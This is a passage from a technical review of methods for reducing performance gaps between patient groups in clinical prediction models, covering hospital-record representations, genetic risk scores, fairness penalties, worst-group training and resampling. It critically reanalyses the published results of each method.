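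Parikh and colleagues agree that the ordinary models in their experiments encoded more information about people's groups than accurate prediction required. They recommend limiting this extra information, and avoiding marginal invariance unless prevalence is nearly equal across groups. Class-conditional alignment needs the recorded outcome of every training patient, so developers can't use it when adapting a model to a new hospital with records that lack outcomes. In that case, marginal alignment at low strength is one option. Changing the training images is a milder approach, and *Drop the shortcuts* reports that it improved fairness and made race harder to detect.

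Brown and colleagues' test can help determine whether it is worthwhile to reduce how strongly a particular model encodes a patient's group. Among their models for detecting an enlarged heart, the gap between Black and white patients was wider in those that encoded race more strongly. Some models with weaker encoding were fairer than the original and just as accurate, so reducing the encoding had a clear benefit. It would have had little benefit for the acne model.

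Nearly all of this evidence comes from images, and it may not carry over to patient records. Probes recovered sex from ordinary X-ray models with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with at most 0.85 from Liao and Voldman's hospital-record models. Jones and colleagues found that invariance was most harmful where group membership was hardest to recover. If the same holds for records, removing group information from them is riskier than removing it from X-rays.

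## Trials of fairness-aware representations on patient records

Several teams have tried to narrow performance gaps by changing how a model represents hospital records, and one team has tried it with genetic data. Some of their methods make the representations of different patient groups more alike, and others rebalance the kinds of data within a record or deal with differences between hospitals. Most of the trials report smaller gaps, but few give each group's error rate. Without those rates, a reader can't tell whether predictions got better for the worse-served group or just got worse for the better-served one.

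### Reweighting and pairing patients

Sivarajkumar, Huang and Wang (2023), in *Fair Patient Model*, changed how much each patient counts while a network learns its representation. Their network is an autoencoder, which adds noise to a record, compresses it to 500 numbers and tries to rebuild the original. Ordinary training minimizes the average rebuilding error, so the larger group has more influence. The Fair Patient Model (FPM) weights each patient's error by the rarity of the patient's sex:

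Loss = (1/n) × Σ_i w_i × ‖x_i − x̂_i‖², where w_i = 1 / (frequency of patient i's sex)

Here x_i is the record and x̂_i is the rebuilt version. Women made up 43% of the patients, so each woman's record counted about 1.3 times as much as each man's. The weighting aims to preserve women's records as faithfully as men's, without making the sexes look alike or hiding anything from the model.

The sample was 34,739 patients from MIMIC-III according to the abstract, but 35,351 according to the methods section. A separate classifier used the 500 numbers to predict death within four periods. The main baseline was the same autoencoder without weights. The last column of the table shows the accuracy of predicting that every patient survives, calculated from deaths in the whole sample.

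| Death within | AUROC, unweighted | AUROC, FPM | Gap in false negative rate, unweighted | Gap, FPM | Accuracy, FPM | Accuracy, all survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.651 | 0.649 | 3.0 points | 4.2 points | 83.8% | 84.0% |
| 60 days | 0.618 | 0.658 | 24.6 points | 0.9 points | 81.3% | 81.4% |
| 90 days | 0.653 | 0.668 | 14.7 points | 4.7 points | 79.5% | 79.6% |
| 1 year | 0.677 | 0.690 | 10.3 points | 3.4 points | 71.9% | 71.2% |

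The gap between the sexes narrowed in three tasks and widened in the 30-day task, although the study describes that result as an improvement too. The predictions were weak in all four tasks, and in three of them FPM was no more accurate than predicting that every patient would survive.

At 30 days, the unweighted model flagged men 0.17 times as often as women, yet the share of deaths it missed differed by just 3 points between the sexes, which suggests that it flagged very few patients of either sex. When flags are that rare, a handful can change the fairness measures substantially. Sivarajkumar and colleagues do not report separate false negative rates for men and women, so it is unclear whether women gained or men lost. They also do not report how much the results varied between training runs.

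FairEHR-CLP, the method for which Wang and colleagues devised the error index described earlier, does try to make groups look alike. For each training patient it creates a synthetic counterpart with a different sex, race, ethnicity, age band and type of insurance but similar health. A generative network produces the counterpart's vital signs and laboratory results, and a language model paraphrases the clinical notes. Training then pulls each patient's representation towards that of their own counterpart and away from other patients' counterparts:

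Loss_k = −log [ e^(sim(k, k′)/τ) / Σ_j e^(sim(k, j′)/τ) ]

In this formula, sim is the similarity of two representations, k′ is patient k's counterpart, j′ runs over the counterparts in the same training batch, and τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. Suppose a batch has two patients, τ is 0.5, and one patient has a similarity of 0.9 to their own counterpart and 0.5 to the other counterpart. The fraction is then 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If both similarities were 0.5, the fraction would be 0.5 and the loss would be 0.69. The full objective adds the error in predicting the outcome.

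This pairing constrains the representations less than marginal invariance does. A group with more kidney disease can keep a different distribution of representations, because each patient's representation only has to resemble that of a counterpart with the same disease. But a 55-year-old may be paired with an 85-year-old who has the same test results, and training then makes their representations similar even when the age difference affects their risk.

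Wang and colleagues tested the method on surgical patients aged 50 or over: 46,933 from Stanford, 4,302 from MIMIC-III and 15,918 from MIMIC-IV. The outcomes were delirium, opioid use disorder and readmission within 30 days. The table gives the results for delirium as mean ± standard deviation over five runs. The error-rate gap is the average difference in true and false positive rates between pairs of groups, in percentage points, averaged over five patient characteristics.

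| Model | Stanford: AUROC | Gap | MIMIC-III: AUROC | Gap | MIMIC-IV: AUROC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General text model (RoBERTa) | 0.862 | 8.7 ± 1.0 | 0.869 | 7.2 ± 0.7 | 0.811 | 5.7 ± 0.5 |
| No demographic inputs | 0.818 | 5.2 ± 0.8 | 0.858 | 5.8 ± 0.7 | 0.794 | 4.9 ± 0.6 |
| Adversarial training | 0.838 | 6.6 ± 0.9 | 0.776 | 7.0 ± 0.9 | 0.766 | 5.3 ± 0.7 |
| FPM | 0.826 | 7.0 ± 0.9 | 0.792 | 6.6 ± 0.8 | 0.731 | 5.6 ± 0.8 |
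| FairEHR-CLP | 0.873 | 5.7 ± 0.7 | 0.897 | 6.2 ± 0.3 | 0.824 | 6.1 ± 0.4 |

On the Stanford data, FairEHR-CLP had a clearly smaller gap and a slightly higher AUROC than RoBERTa, which had no fairness training. On MIMIC-IV, FairEHR-CLP's gap was slightly larger than RoBERTa's.

The simplest remedy, leaving out demographic details, produced a smaller gap than FairEHR-CLP in all nine combinations of dataset and outcome, though in seven of them the difference was no larger than the variation between runs. FairEHR-CLP's advantage was accuracy, with an AUROC on average 5.8% higher than that of the model without demographic details.

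### Weighting notes and codes by fairness

The model in *Equitable Electronic Health Record Prediction with FAME* (Hooman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) processes demographic details, structured clinical data and notes separately, much as the claims model separates types of code. It then uses patients' age, ethnicity and insurance to weight each kind of data.

Each kind of data m starts with a weight of one third. After each round of training, the model measures how unevenly errors fall across groups when it predicts from that kind of data alone, and updates the weight:

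new w_m = old w_m + 0.5 × (largest index − index_m)

It then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If the index is 0.06 for demographics, 0.02 for clinical data and 0.01 for notes, the weights after one update are 0.319, 0.338 and 0.343, so data with more even errors gradually gain influence. A learned gate also adjusts individual features.

The index is a corrected version of the one from FairEHR-CLP. If d_s is group s's deviation from the overall error rate, scaled as before, the new index is (1/|S|) × √(Σ_s d_s²). Squaring prevents positive and negative deviations from cancelling, so the earlier example of two equal groups with error rates of 5% and 25% now scores 0.083 instead of zero. But because the division by the number of groups is outside the square root, the same deviation in every group gives a lower score when there are more groups.

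FAME also includes the index in its training objective, which is prediction error + λ × index. A low index on the test patients therefore partly reflects what the model was trained to do. The gap in true and false positive rates is a more independent check, though it is related to the index.

The way FAME chooses its weights has a weakness. It measures the fairness of each kind of data with a small prediction layer that is never trained, so the layer's predictions are essentially arbitrary. If it happened to predict survival for everyone, each group's error rate would equal its death rate, and the index would measure differences in mortality rather than anything about the notes or codes.

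Hooman and colleagues tested FAME on 33,721 intensive care patients in MIMIC-III, using data from the first 24 hours. The table shows averages over five runs, but they report no spread. The "Fairness weights only" version leaves out the feature gate.

| Model | Death: AUROC | Error-rate gap | Ventilation: AUROC | Error-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demographic inputs | 0.90 | 5.8 | 0.78 | 2.6 |
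| Adversarial training | 0.93 | 9.9 | 0.84 | 15.7 |
| FPM | 0.93 | 14.1 | 0.83 | 13.5 |
| FairEHR-CLP | 0.92 | 16.1 | 0.84 | 16.4 |
| Notes only | 0.93 | 4.8 | 0.78 | 2.8 |
| All data, equal weights | 0.93 | 6.9 | 0.83 | 6.9 |
| Fairness weights only | 0.92 | 7.0 | 0.88 | 7.2 |
| Full FAME | 0.94 | 4.3 | 0.84 | 0.6 |

Full FAME had the smallest gap in both tasks without losing accuracy, but the fairness weights on their own did no better than equal weights. The strength of the fairness term, λ, doesn't explain the gain well either. Among values from 0.2 to 1, the index was best at 0.2 and worst at 1, where the team thinks the model had failed to learn properly. Full FAME also had a worse index for ventilation than the model without demographics (2.8% against 1.3%).

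In a third task, predicting a stay of at least seven days, FAME reached an AUROC of 1.00 and a gap of 0.06 points. First-day hospital records could not predict week-long stays this accurately, so information from later in the stay probably reached the model. A model that makes no errors has no gap between groups, so this result is not evidence about fairness.

The ranking of the older methods also changed. FairEHR-CLP had a smaller gap than adversarial training in eight of nine comparisons in the study that introduced it, but a larger gap for both death and ventilation in Hooman and colleagues' reruns. The two studies used different patients and outcomes, and researchers may also tune their own method more carefully than its competitors.

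### Training on one racial group and testing on others

In *Fair and robust early readmission risk prediction from electronic health records*, Lu and Xu (2026) set a harder test by training a model on patients with diabetes from one racial group and evaluating it on three groups absent from the training data. The model predicted readmission within 30 days. The data came from 130 US hospitals between 1999 and 2008, with 76,099 records for white patients, 19,210 for Black patients, 2,037 for Hispanic patients and 641 for Asian patients.

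Their method has two parts. A diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data, first generates synthetic patients to fill out patterns that are rare in the training group. A second network then splits each patient's representation into parts intended to hold stable disease information, information that varies between groups, and information for the final prediction. The team calls the result causal-invariant, while acknowledging that observational records cannot establish the true causes. Training minimizes the prediction error plus λ times an alignment term:

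L_inv = average of ‖z_i − z̃_j‖² over every real patient i and synthetic patient j

This term does not compare racial groups, because the training patients and the data behind the synthetic patients all come from one group. The average squared distance over all pairs equals the spread of the real patients, plus the spread of the synthetic patients, plus the squared distance between their centres. Even if the two sets matched perfectly, the term would therefore keep pulling all patients towards a single point, whether or not they will return to hospital, and only the prediction error would counteract this.

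The study compares the method with five published techniques, but most of those techniques have AUROCs below 0.5, which is worse than guessing and suggests a problem in how they were set up. The team's own baseline, which leaves out the synthetic patients and the invariance step, is a better comparison. The table shows results after training on white patients.

| Test group | AUROC, baseline | AUROC, full method | Accuracy, baseline | Accuracy, full method |
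|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.662 | 0.723 | 41.1% | 69.4% |
| Black | 0.628 | 0.647 | 36.6% | 58.1% |
| Hispanic | 0.627 | 0.669 | 40.8% | 70.0% |

All three test groups gained, and their AUROC gains exceeded the standard deviation across five training runs, which was under 0.01. That standard deviation does not include the uncertainty from testing on a small group. If about a tenth of the Asian patients' records led to readmission, roughly 65 did, and the margin of error on an AUROC near 0.7 would be about 0.07 either way. Comparing two models on the same patients reduces that uncertainty but does not remove it. The gap among the three groups widened from 0.035 to 0.076 because the group with the highest AUROC gained most.

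The large rise in accuracy mostly reflects the model flagging fewer patients for readmission. After training on Asian patients, the baseline was right for 11.2% of Black patients, 11.3% of white patients and 10.4% of Hispanic patients. A model that flagged nearly everyone would have similar accuracy if about 11% of patients were readmitted. The full method raised accuracy for Black patients to 44.8%, but their AUROC stayed at 0.546, so it ranked their risk no better than the baseline did. If this reading is right, flagging nobody would be correct about 89% of the time, which is higher than any accuracy in the study.

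Lu and Xu report that the average gap in true and false positive rates between white patients and the other groups fell from 0.191 to 0.061. They do not report how much this measure varied between runs or the rates for each group. The model flagged far fewer patients while the threshold stayed at 0.5, so the gap could have narrowed partly because scores moved relative to the threshold. A hospital could test this by choosing a threshold for the baseline that flags the same number of patients.

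### Differences between hospitals and between tests

Two 2026 designs address data heterogeneity at its source instead of starting from race, sex or age. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift*, tried to remove traces of hospital practice, such as which tests doctors order and how staff write up a visit. Their objective is:

L = L_outcome + γ × Σ ‖w_e − w_e′‖² − λ × L_hospital

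L_hospital is the error of an adversary that tries to identify the hospital from the representation. The middle term compares w_e and w_e′, the weights of the best linear predictors for hospitals e and e′. It penalizes representations for which the best predictor differs between hospitals.

The team trained models on patient records from three hospital systems and tested them on records from a fourth. The models predicted death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and acute deterioration within 48 hours. They all had the same structure and about 40 million parameters.

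| Training | AUROC, training hospitals | AUROC, new hospital | Expected calibration error, new hospital | Hospital identified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in hidden codes first | 0.861 | 0.812 | 0.061 | 78.4% |
| Ordinary | 0.865 | 0.819 | 0.055 | 72.1% |
| Practice-invariant | 0.867 | 0.842 | 0.039 | 39.7% |

The method raised AUROC at the new hospital by 2.3 to 3.0 points over these two baselines and roughly halved the drop seen there with ordinary training. Removing either extra term lowered the AUROC, to 0.831 without the adversary and 0.834 without the penalty on differing rules. Guessing among three hospitals of equal size would be right a third of the time, so the representation had lost most of the easily recoverable information about the hospital.

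Zhang and Li report no results by patient group, so the trial does not show whether any gap between groups narrowed. The hospital's overall AUROC would improve even if, for example, it rose from 0.84 to 0.88 for insured patients and stayed at 0.78 for uninsured ones. Zhang and Li also tested on only one held-out hospital, which they do not name, and do not report how much results varied between runs.

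The method assumes that a hospital's practices affect the record but not the patient's outcome. This is plausible for note-writing style but much less so when the outcome is readmission, which depends on when the hospital discharges patients. Zhang and Li say their adversary makes representations similar across hospitals among patients with the same outcome. As specified, however, the adversary receives only the representation, not the outcome, so it encourages similarity across all patients regardless of outcome (marginal invariance). This has proven drawbacks when the outcome is more common in some groups than in others.

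*Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026) deals with patients who have had different tests. A group is either patients with the same set of recorded variables or patients from one hospital. Each group has its own encoder, which turns its variables into a representation of a common form, and one shared final step makes the prediction. Training also pulls the representations of patients with the same outcome towards a common point, or anchor, whichever tests they had, which is a form of class-conditional invariance across types of record.

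Many methods for helping the worst-served group concentrate on the group with the largest error. But a group may have a large error because its tests say little about the outcome. Konti and colleagues therefore minimize the worst excess loss:

minimize over models f: max over groups g of [ L_g(f) − L_g* ]

L_g is a group's current error, and L_g* is an estimate of the lowest error any model of this kind could reach with the group's variables. Suppose people with only a questionnaire have an error of 0.60 and an estimated minimum of 0.58, while people with full laboratory results have an error of 0.40 and an estimated minimum of 0.25. Ordinary worst-group training concentrates on the first group because its error is higher, though that error can fall by only 0.02, whereas training on excess loss (L_g − L_g*) concentrates on the second, where error can fall by 0.15.

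This is a sensible use of training effort, but it would do little for Daniel, whose record is nearly empty because he puts off care. His group's minimum is high, so its excess is small and training gives the group little weight.

Each experiment used ten random seeds. One used data from NHANES, a US health survey, to predict cardiovascular disease in 17,005 adults, divided into three groups by how much of the assessment they had completed. The study reports the worst group's accuracy and the range across groups, which add up to the best group's accuracy. Accuracy presumably gives equal total weight to people with and without the disease, since only 10.5% had it.

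| Method | Worst group | Best group | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each group | 60.8% | 71.8% | 11.0 |
| REMIND, an existing method for mixed tests | 65.2% | 76.3% | 11.1 |
| Only variables that everyone has, with worst-group training | 66.5% | 72.3% | 5.8 |
| Konti and colleagues' method | 65.7% | 74.2% | 8.5 |

The new method had a smaller gap than separate models because it raised accuracy more in the worst group than in the best. Its gap was also 2.6 points smaller than REMIND's, but 2.1 of those points came from lower accuracy in the best group. Discarding every variable that was missing for some patients produced the smallest gap. This slightly raised the worst group's accuracy but lowered the best group's by 4 points relative to REMIND.

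In a second experiment, on 128,680 breast imaging records, the new method had a worst-group loss of 1.05, compared with 2.44 to 3.69 for the three existing methods that handle mixed tests. Assigning equal probability to the four possible answers would give a loss of 1.39, so the existing methods were badly overconfident in their worst group. Two of them had worst-group accuracy similar to or slightly higher than the new method's 62.2%, and the third scored 61.4%.

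In a test on 920 heart patients from four hospitals, designed so that no two hospitals shared a variable, the new method had a higher worst-group excess loss than all three existing methods, and the difference was statistically significant. This was probably because the hospitals had too few patients for reliable estimates of their minimum errors. Allowing for uncertainty lowered one hospital's estimate from 0.237 to 0.027.

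The anchors reduced the distance between groups' representations by a factor of 3 to 18, and in NHANES it fell from 0.53 to 0.03. Their effect on prediction error was mixed, and among the heart patients they raised the excess loss. Making representations more alike therefore did not reliably improve predictions for the group that needed it most. The study does not report gaps by race or sex. Each hospital has its own encoder, so a new hospital would have to train one before using the model.

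### Separating ancestry from disease

Genetic risk scores provide a clearer example of better predictions for under-represented groups. Most of the data behind these scores come from people of European ancestry, and the scores predict less well for other people. *Improving genetic risk prediction across diverse population by disentangling ancestry representations* (Gyawali, Le Guen and colleagues, 2023) introduces DisPred, a method that predicts Alzheimer's disease from 3,892 genetic variants.

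DisPred uses an autoencoder that divides its representation into two parts, z_a for ancestry and z_d for disease:

L = L_rebuild + α_a × L_contrast(z_a) + α_d × L_contrast(z_d)

The first contrastive term makes z_a similar for people of the same ancestry. The second makes z_d similar for people with the same disease status, whatever their ancestry. A linear model then predicts the disease from z_d, and DisPred combines this prediction with one made from the original variants. Training requires ancestry labels, but scoring a new person does not.

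The team trained the model on a US Alzheimer's study and tested it on other participants from that study and on UK Biobank, a large British research cohort. The model had the highest AUROC of the methods compared for 169 people of African ancestry and 916 of mixed ancestry in the US data. It also did best for 8,083 people of South Asian ancestry in the British data, although the training data had no South Asian group. The British outcome relied on relatives' diagnoses, making it a rougher measure of the disease.

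In an earlier version of the study with the same title (Gyawali, Le Guen and colleagues, 2022), DisPred's AUROC for people of mixed ancestry was 0.616 in the US data. The best result for Europeans in that data was 0.653, from a linear model trained only on Europeans, with DisPred second. In UK Biobank, DisPred reached 0.669 for mixed ancestry, almost the same as the linear model's 0.670 for Europeans. DisPred therefore improved predictions for the under-represented groups, but its predictions for Europeans were slightly worse than the Europeans-only model's.

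It is less clear how much of DisPred's advantage comes from separating ancestry. The main competing models were trained only on Europeans, while DisPred was trained on everyone, so part of the advantage may come from more diverse data. An adversarial network trained on everyone generally did poorly, which suggests that diverse data were not enough for that method. A linear model trained on everyone would be a better control. DisPred's final score also includes a prediction from the original variants, which can reintroduce ancestry information. The evidence that z_d contains no ancestry information is a two-dimensional plot, which is a weaker test than the probes that recovered sex from X-ray representations.

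Later work has also tried approaches other than removing ancestry. *Multi-megabase scale genome interpretation with genetic language models* (2025) added predictions from Phenformer, a model that reads long stretches of the genome, to existing risk scores for six diseases. The average AUROC rose by up to 11.2% for people of non-European ancestry and 4.2% for people of mixed ancestry. The study attributes these gains to the wider genetic context. *Beyond Discrete Ancestry Groups* (2026) models ancestry as a continuum rather than as separate categories when predicting cancer outcomes.

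### Who gains, and whether the gains would last

The trials differ in how much they reveal about a narrower gap.

| Method | Results by group | Test in a new hospital or cohort | Fairness measure in the training objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPM | Only differences between the sexes | No | No |
| FairEHR-CLP | Averages over pairs of groups | No, retrained on each dataset | No |
| FAME | Averages over pairs of groups | No | Yes |
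| Lu and Xu's readmission model | AUROC and accuracy by race, but not error rates | No | No |
| Practice-invariant learning | None for patient groups | Yes, one hospital | Not applicable |
| Group-robust learning | Worst group and range, by tests or hospital | No | Yes, worst excess loss |
| DisPred | AUROC by ancestry | Yes, UK Biobank | No |

DisPred provides the best evidence that a worse-served group improved, and the readmission model provides weaker evidence. In the NHANES results, the same method looks like an improvement when compared with separate models but mostly like levelling down when compared with REMIND, so the answer can depend heavily on the baseline. For FPM, FairEHR-CLP and FAME, the published differences and averages could reflect either improvement or levelling down. Overall accuracy held up in most of these trials, which makes severe levelling down unlikely for a large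 group, but a small group could lose considerable accuracy without changing the average.

FairEHR-CLP's gains over models without fairness training sometimes exceed the variation between runs, but its differences from models that simply omit demographics mostly do not. In the FAME study, omitting demographics also produced a smaller gap between groups than adversarial training, FPM and FairEHR-CLP for both death and ventilation. A new fairness method should have to beat this baseline, preferably on accuracy and error rates within each group.

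None of the trials on hospital records measured gaps by race, sex, age or insurance in a hospital that had not supplied training data. In the X-ray experiments, a small gap in Boston did not reliably predict the gap elsewhere, so the results from MIMIC alone may not hold in other hospitals. Researchers using Zhang and Li's design could measure these gaps with little extra work by reporting false negative rates and calibration for each patient group at the fourth hospital, with and without the invariance terms.

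## Training, sampling, thresholds and new data compared

A new representation is worth its complexity only if it works better than simpler remedies, and few of the trials on hospital records tested whether it did. Developers can also change the training objective, the mix of training patients, the threshold for flagging a patient, or the data themselves. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, a systematic review, found that 60% of studies changed the algorithm's design, for example by adding or leaving out race. Another 29% acted before training, mostly by resampling or reweighting patients. The natural benchmark for all of these remedies is a pooled model, a single model trained on all patients to minimize average error.

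### Penalizing differences between groups

A fairness penalty adds a term to what the model minimizes:

minimize: average prediction error + λ × R

R measures how far predictions differ between groups, and λ sets its weight. R encourages demographic parity if it compares each group's predicted risks with those of all patients, and equalized odds if it makes that comparison separately among patients with and without the outcome. A simple version of R sums the squared differences between each group's average prediction and the overall average. If the averages are 12% and 8% in two groups and 10% overall, R is 0.02² + 0.02², or 0.0008. Another version measures the difference in predictions with the maximum mean discrepancy, which some methods use to align representations.

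In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah tested six such penalties at ten strengths on 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient characteristic. The data covered 198,644 Stanford hospital patients, 8.1 million people in an insurance database and 26,170 intensive care patients in MIMIC-III. The outcomes were death, readmission and a long stay.

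With few exceptions, penalties meant to equalize error rates made predictions worse in every group, and more so as λ increased. AUROC fell and calibration generally worsened. In one case, the strongest penalty increased the difference it was meant to reduce, with the measured difference between men and women who were readmitted rising from 0.0056 to 0.0069.

Parity penalties had more varied effects, sometimes improving results for a group. In the pooled model of readmission at Stanford, AUROC was 0.66 for Black patients, 0.71 for white patients and 0.77 to 0.80 for the other groups. A parity penalty raised it to 0.69 for Black patients. That improvement would matter if it held up, but the test set was only a tenth of the patients and included about 45 readmissions of Black patients. With so few cases, the margin of error on an AUROC is about 0.09 either way.

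The team acknowledges that a penalty may reduce accuracy more than a constraint, which sets a limit on the gap instead of penalizing it. Wang and colleagues tested a constraint in 2026, using 366,825 episodes of outpatient treatment for opioid addiction. Their method minimizes prediction error while keeping each gap in error rates below a tolerance ε. It trains a series of classifiers, reweighting the patients after each one, and the final model picks among them at random.

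Without any remedy, models that predicted who would leave treatment early had false positive rates 25 to 30 percentage points higher for Black patients than for white patients. The actual rates of leaving early differed much less, at 60% for Black patients and 53% for white patients. The constraint cut the gap in false positive rates to between 1 and 5 points in the three types of model that could use it. But it often did so by raising the error rate for at least one group, much as in the earlier study.

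### Training for the worst-served group

Worst-group training avoids rewarding a model for doing worse on the better-served group. It looks for the model f whose largest group error is as small as possible:

minimize over models f: max over groups g of L_g(f)

Training on the worst-served group alone would not work, because another group could then become the worst. The usual algorithm gives each group a weight w_g and alternates between two steps. It updates the weights, then adjusts the model to reduce the weighted sum of the groups' errors. The update is:

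new w_g = w_g × e^(η × L_g) / Σ_h [w_h × e^(η × L_h)]

η controls how fast the weights change. Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have errors of 0.6 and 0.4. With η = 1, the weights become 0.55 and 0.45 after one round. If the errors stayed the same for ten rounds, the weights would reach 0.88 and 0.12.

Konti and colleagues justify this approach using differences in patients' records rather than demographics. When patients are grouped by which tests they had, ordinary training weights each group by how often doctors ordered each combination of tests. Clinical practice may change, and a model with a low average error today could then do badly.

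The usual measure of error is larger in groups where the outcome is more common. At Stanford, 0.6% of patients aged 30 to 44 and 4.1% of those aged 75 to 89 died in hospital. A model that gave everyone the average risk for their age group would have a loss of about 0.04 in the younger group and 0.17 in the older one. Worst-group training would therefore concentrate on the older patients, whether or not their predictions could improve.

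Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, tried five versions of worst-group training. One subtracts the part of the loss that comes from prevalence, two adjust for group size, and one sets the group weights by AUROC. They also trained separate models for each group, drew equal numbers from each group during training, and chose among trained models by their performance in the worst-served group. They compared these approaches with a pooled model on five tasks, using data from 212,140 Stanford patients and from intensive care patients in MIMIC-III (21,139) and eICU (30,680).

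The pooled model for predicting deaths at Stanford performed unequally across groups, with an AUROC of 0.85 for women and 0.78 for men. Its AUROC was 0.89 for patients aged 30 to 44, but only 0.73 for both the youngest and the oldest. Worst-group training brought just one improvement on this task, slightly better calibration for the oldest patients. When the groups were age bands, it reduced AUROC and worsened calibration, mainly for younger patients. In the intensive care data, the pooled model was best overall and in every group, including the worst-served.

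A few simpler methods helped in some comparisons. Sampling equal numbers of patients from each racial group cut the calibration error for Black patients from 0.0065 to 0.0030. Choosing models by worst-group AUROC raised AUROC for women by 0.007, but the models already performed better for women than for men. With so many comparisons, some gains of this size would appear by chance.

Pfohl and colleagues concluded that closing such gaps may require larger samples of the groups concerned, or new variables that make the outcome less noisy. For example, the Stanford data contained about 160 deaths among Black patients, of which about 100 were available for training. Weighting can give those deaths more influence on the model, but it cannot add more deaths to learn from. The team did not collect new data, so they based their recommendation on the failure of the alternatives. They also note that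 they used flexible models and large databases, and that worst-group methods might help more with simpler models or smaller samples.

Worst-group training can also protect only labelled groups. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) includes a proof that, for some group left out of the objective, worst-group training either does not improve on ordinary training or allows a solution with higher error. Daniel belongs to an unlabelled group, since hospitals rarely record who delays appointments because of cost.

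### Balancing the training patients

Balancing changes how much each group contributes to training. In *Beyond Demographic Balance*, Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026) tried it on a model that predicts death in intensive care, with 17,883 stays from MIMIC-IV for training and 4,400 for testing. They divided patients into 30 combinations of ethnicity, gender and insurance, and sampled the same number of stays from each, set by the size of the smallest. They then froze the representation and retrained only the final part of the model on this balanced sample.

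The sampling ignored whether patients had died. Balancing deaths as well would have changed the death rate that the model learned for each group, and the team wanted to isolate the effect of demographic balance. Balancing left a small sample. If the training data had the same mix of patients as the test data, the smallest demographic combination would contain about 37 stays, and the balanced sample about 1,100.

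The best remedy depended on the measure. Reweighting the patients, which the team included for comparison, gave high accuracy, a high AUROC and almost no false positives, so an auditor who looked only at false positive rates would have picked it. But it missed most deaths, with a median sensitivity that ranged from about 15% to 45% across ethnic groups, compared with roughly 70% to 96% for the other models.

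Balanced retraining lowered the false positive rate from about 31% to 23% for Medicare patients, and from 23% to 18% for both Medicaid patients and those with other insurance. Sensitivity stayed at around 80% or higher in these groups. But the comparison used a 50% threshold for every model, and a model with a high AUROC and low sensitivity may only need a lower threshold. Testing every model at the same share of flagged patients would show how much of the difference comes from the training.

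Balancing the 30 combinations did not equalize performance across them. The retrained model correctly predicted 81% of deaths among Black patients. It predicted 17 of 18 deaths among Black women with Medicare, but only 2 of 5 among Black women in the "other" insurance category. The 95% confidence interval for that second rate runs from 12% to 77%, so the comparison suggests a difference but does not establish one. False positive rates also differed among larger groups, ranging from 21% to 37% across four combinations within the "other" ethnic category, each with at least 24 deaths.

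Wang and colleagues used a form of reweighting that does take outcomes into account. For group a and outcome y, each patient's weight is:

w(a, y) = P(a) × P(y) / P(a, y)

This makes group and outcome statistically unrelated in the weighted data. In the team's data, a Black patient who left treatment early gets a weight of 0.90, and one who completed it gets 1.15. These modest weights reduced the racial gap in false positive rates to between 1 and 5 points. However, when the team applied the method to age, the gap widened in two of the four models, including the one with the best overall AUROC, where it rose from 5.3 to 7.5 points.

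### Duplicating one group's cases

*Subpopulation-specific machine learning prognosis for underrepresented patients with double prioritized bias correction* (Afrose, Song and colleagues, 2022) combines resampling with a separate model for each group. Its method, double-prioritized sampling, keeps all patients in the training data and adds copies of the records of patients in one group who had the rarer outcome, such as Black patients who died. It trains 20 candidate models, using from 0 to 19 added copies of each of these records, and selects one by its accuracy on separate patients. The hospital would use the chosen model only for that group. Unlike a model trained on Black patients alone, it can also learn from other patients' data.

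This raised sensitivity in most of the groups for which the original models performed poorly. Sensitivity for predicting death within five years of a breast cancer diagnosis rose from 62% to 78% among Asian patients and from 58% to 75% among patients in their forties.

Some of the reported gains look larger because they are measured against a baseline that performed worse than the original model. The team states that sensitivity for hospital deaths among Black patients rose by 163% relative to a model with a separate threshold for that group. Since sensitivity cannot exceed 100%, that baseline caught at most 38% of those deaths, while the original model, using the same threshold for all groups, caught 50%.

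Copying deaths also raises predicted risks, so a model will tend to flag more patients. In the breast cancer task, two race variables were among the six most influential inputs of the model for Asian patients, and race mattered more than in the original model. This suggests that the method works partly by raising the predicted risk of anyone recorded as Asian, which has much the same effect as lowering that group's threshold. For hospital deaths, the model built for Black patients also had higher sensitivity for Hispanic and Asian patients than any other model, including those built for them. That is hard to explain if each model had learned something specific to its group.

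Afrose and colleagues got similar results by giving the chosen cases larger weights instead of copying them. The method would be better than changing the threshold only if it caught more deaths at the same false positive rate, which sensitivity alone cannot show.

### A workflow that improved one measure and worsened another

In *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care* (JMIR AI, 2026), Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An planned a workflow with separate stages for unrepresentative samples, proxies for race, suspect records and changes over time. They did not run the stages for proxies and changes over time because the thresholds and dates these needed were unavailable. Their final comparison was between an ordinary model of 30-day readmission and one that added weights for racial representation and inputs that mark missing data.

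The table shows results for 20,203 hospital stays of patients with diabetes. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. The sensitivity ratio divides the lowest sensitivity of any racial group by the highest, so 1 means that sensitivity is equal across groups.

| Measure | Ordinary model | With weights and missing-data inputs |
|---|---|---|
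| AUROC | 0.648 | 0.640 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.231 | 0.213 |
| Demographic parity gap | 0.206 | 0.124 |
| Sensitivity ratio | 0.444 | 0.291 |

The shares of patients flagged became more alike across racial groups, but the shares of readmissions caught became less alike. For both fairness measures, the two models' confidence intervals overlap. An earlier version of the study reported that the workflow improved accuracy and fairness together, but this rerun did not reproduce that result.

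Both models also have poor Brier scores, although the revised model's is better. About 11% of stays led to readmission, so assigning every stay a risk of 11% would score 0.099, less than half of either model's score. Both models greatly overestimated risk, the revised one probably by a little less. If so, it may have flagged fewer patients in every group, which shrinks a parity gap without making the model fairer.

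In a separate test on synthetic Medicare claims, the parity gap grew from 0.693 to 0.730 and AUROC barely changed. Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An describe their findings as a trade-off rather than a general improvement.

### Group-specific thresholds

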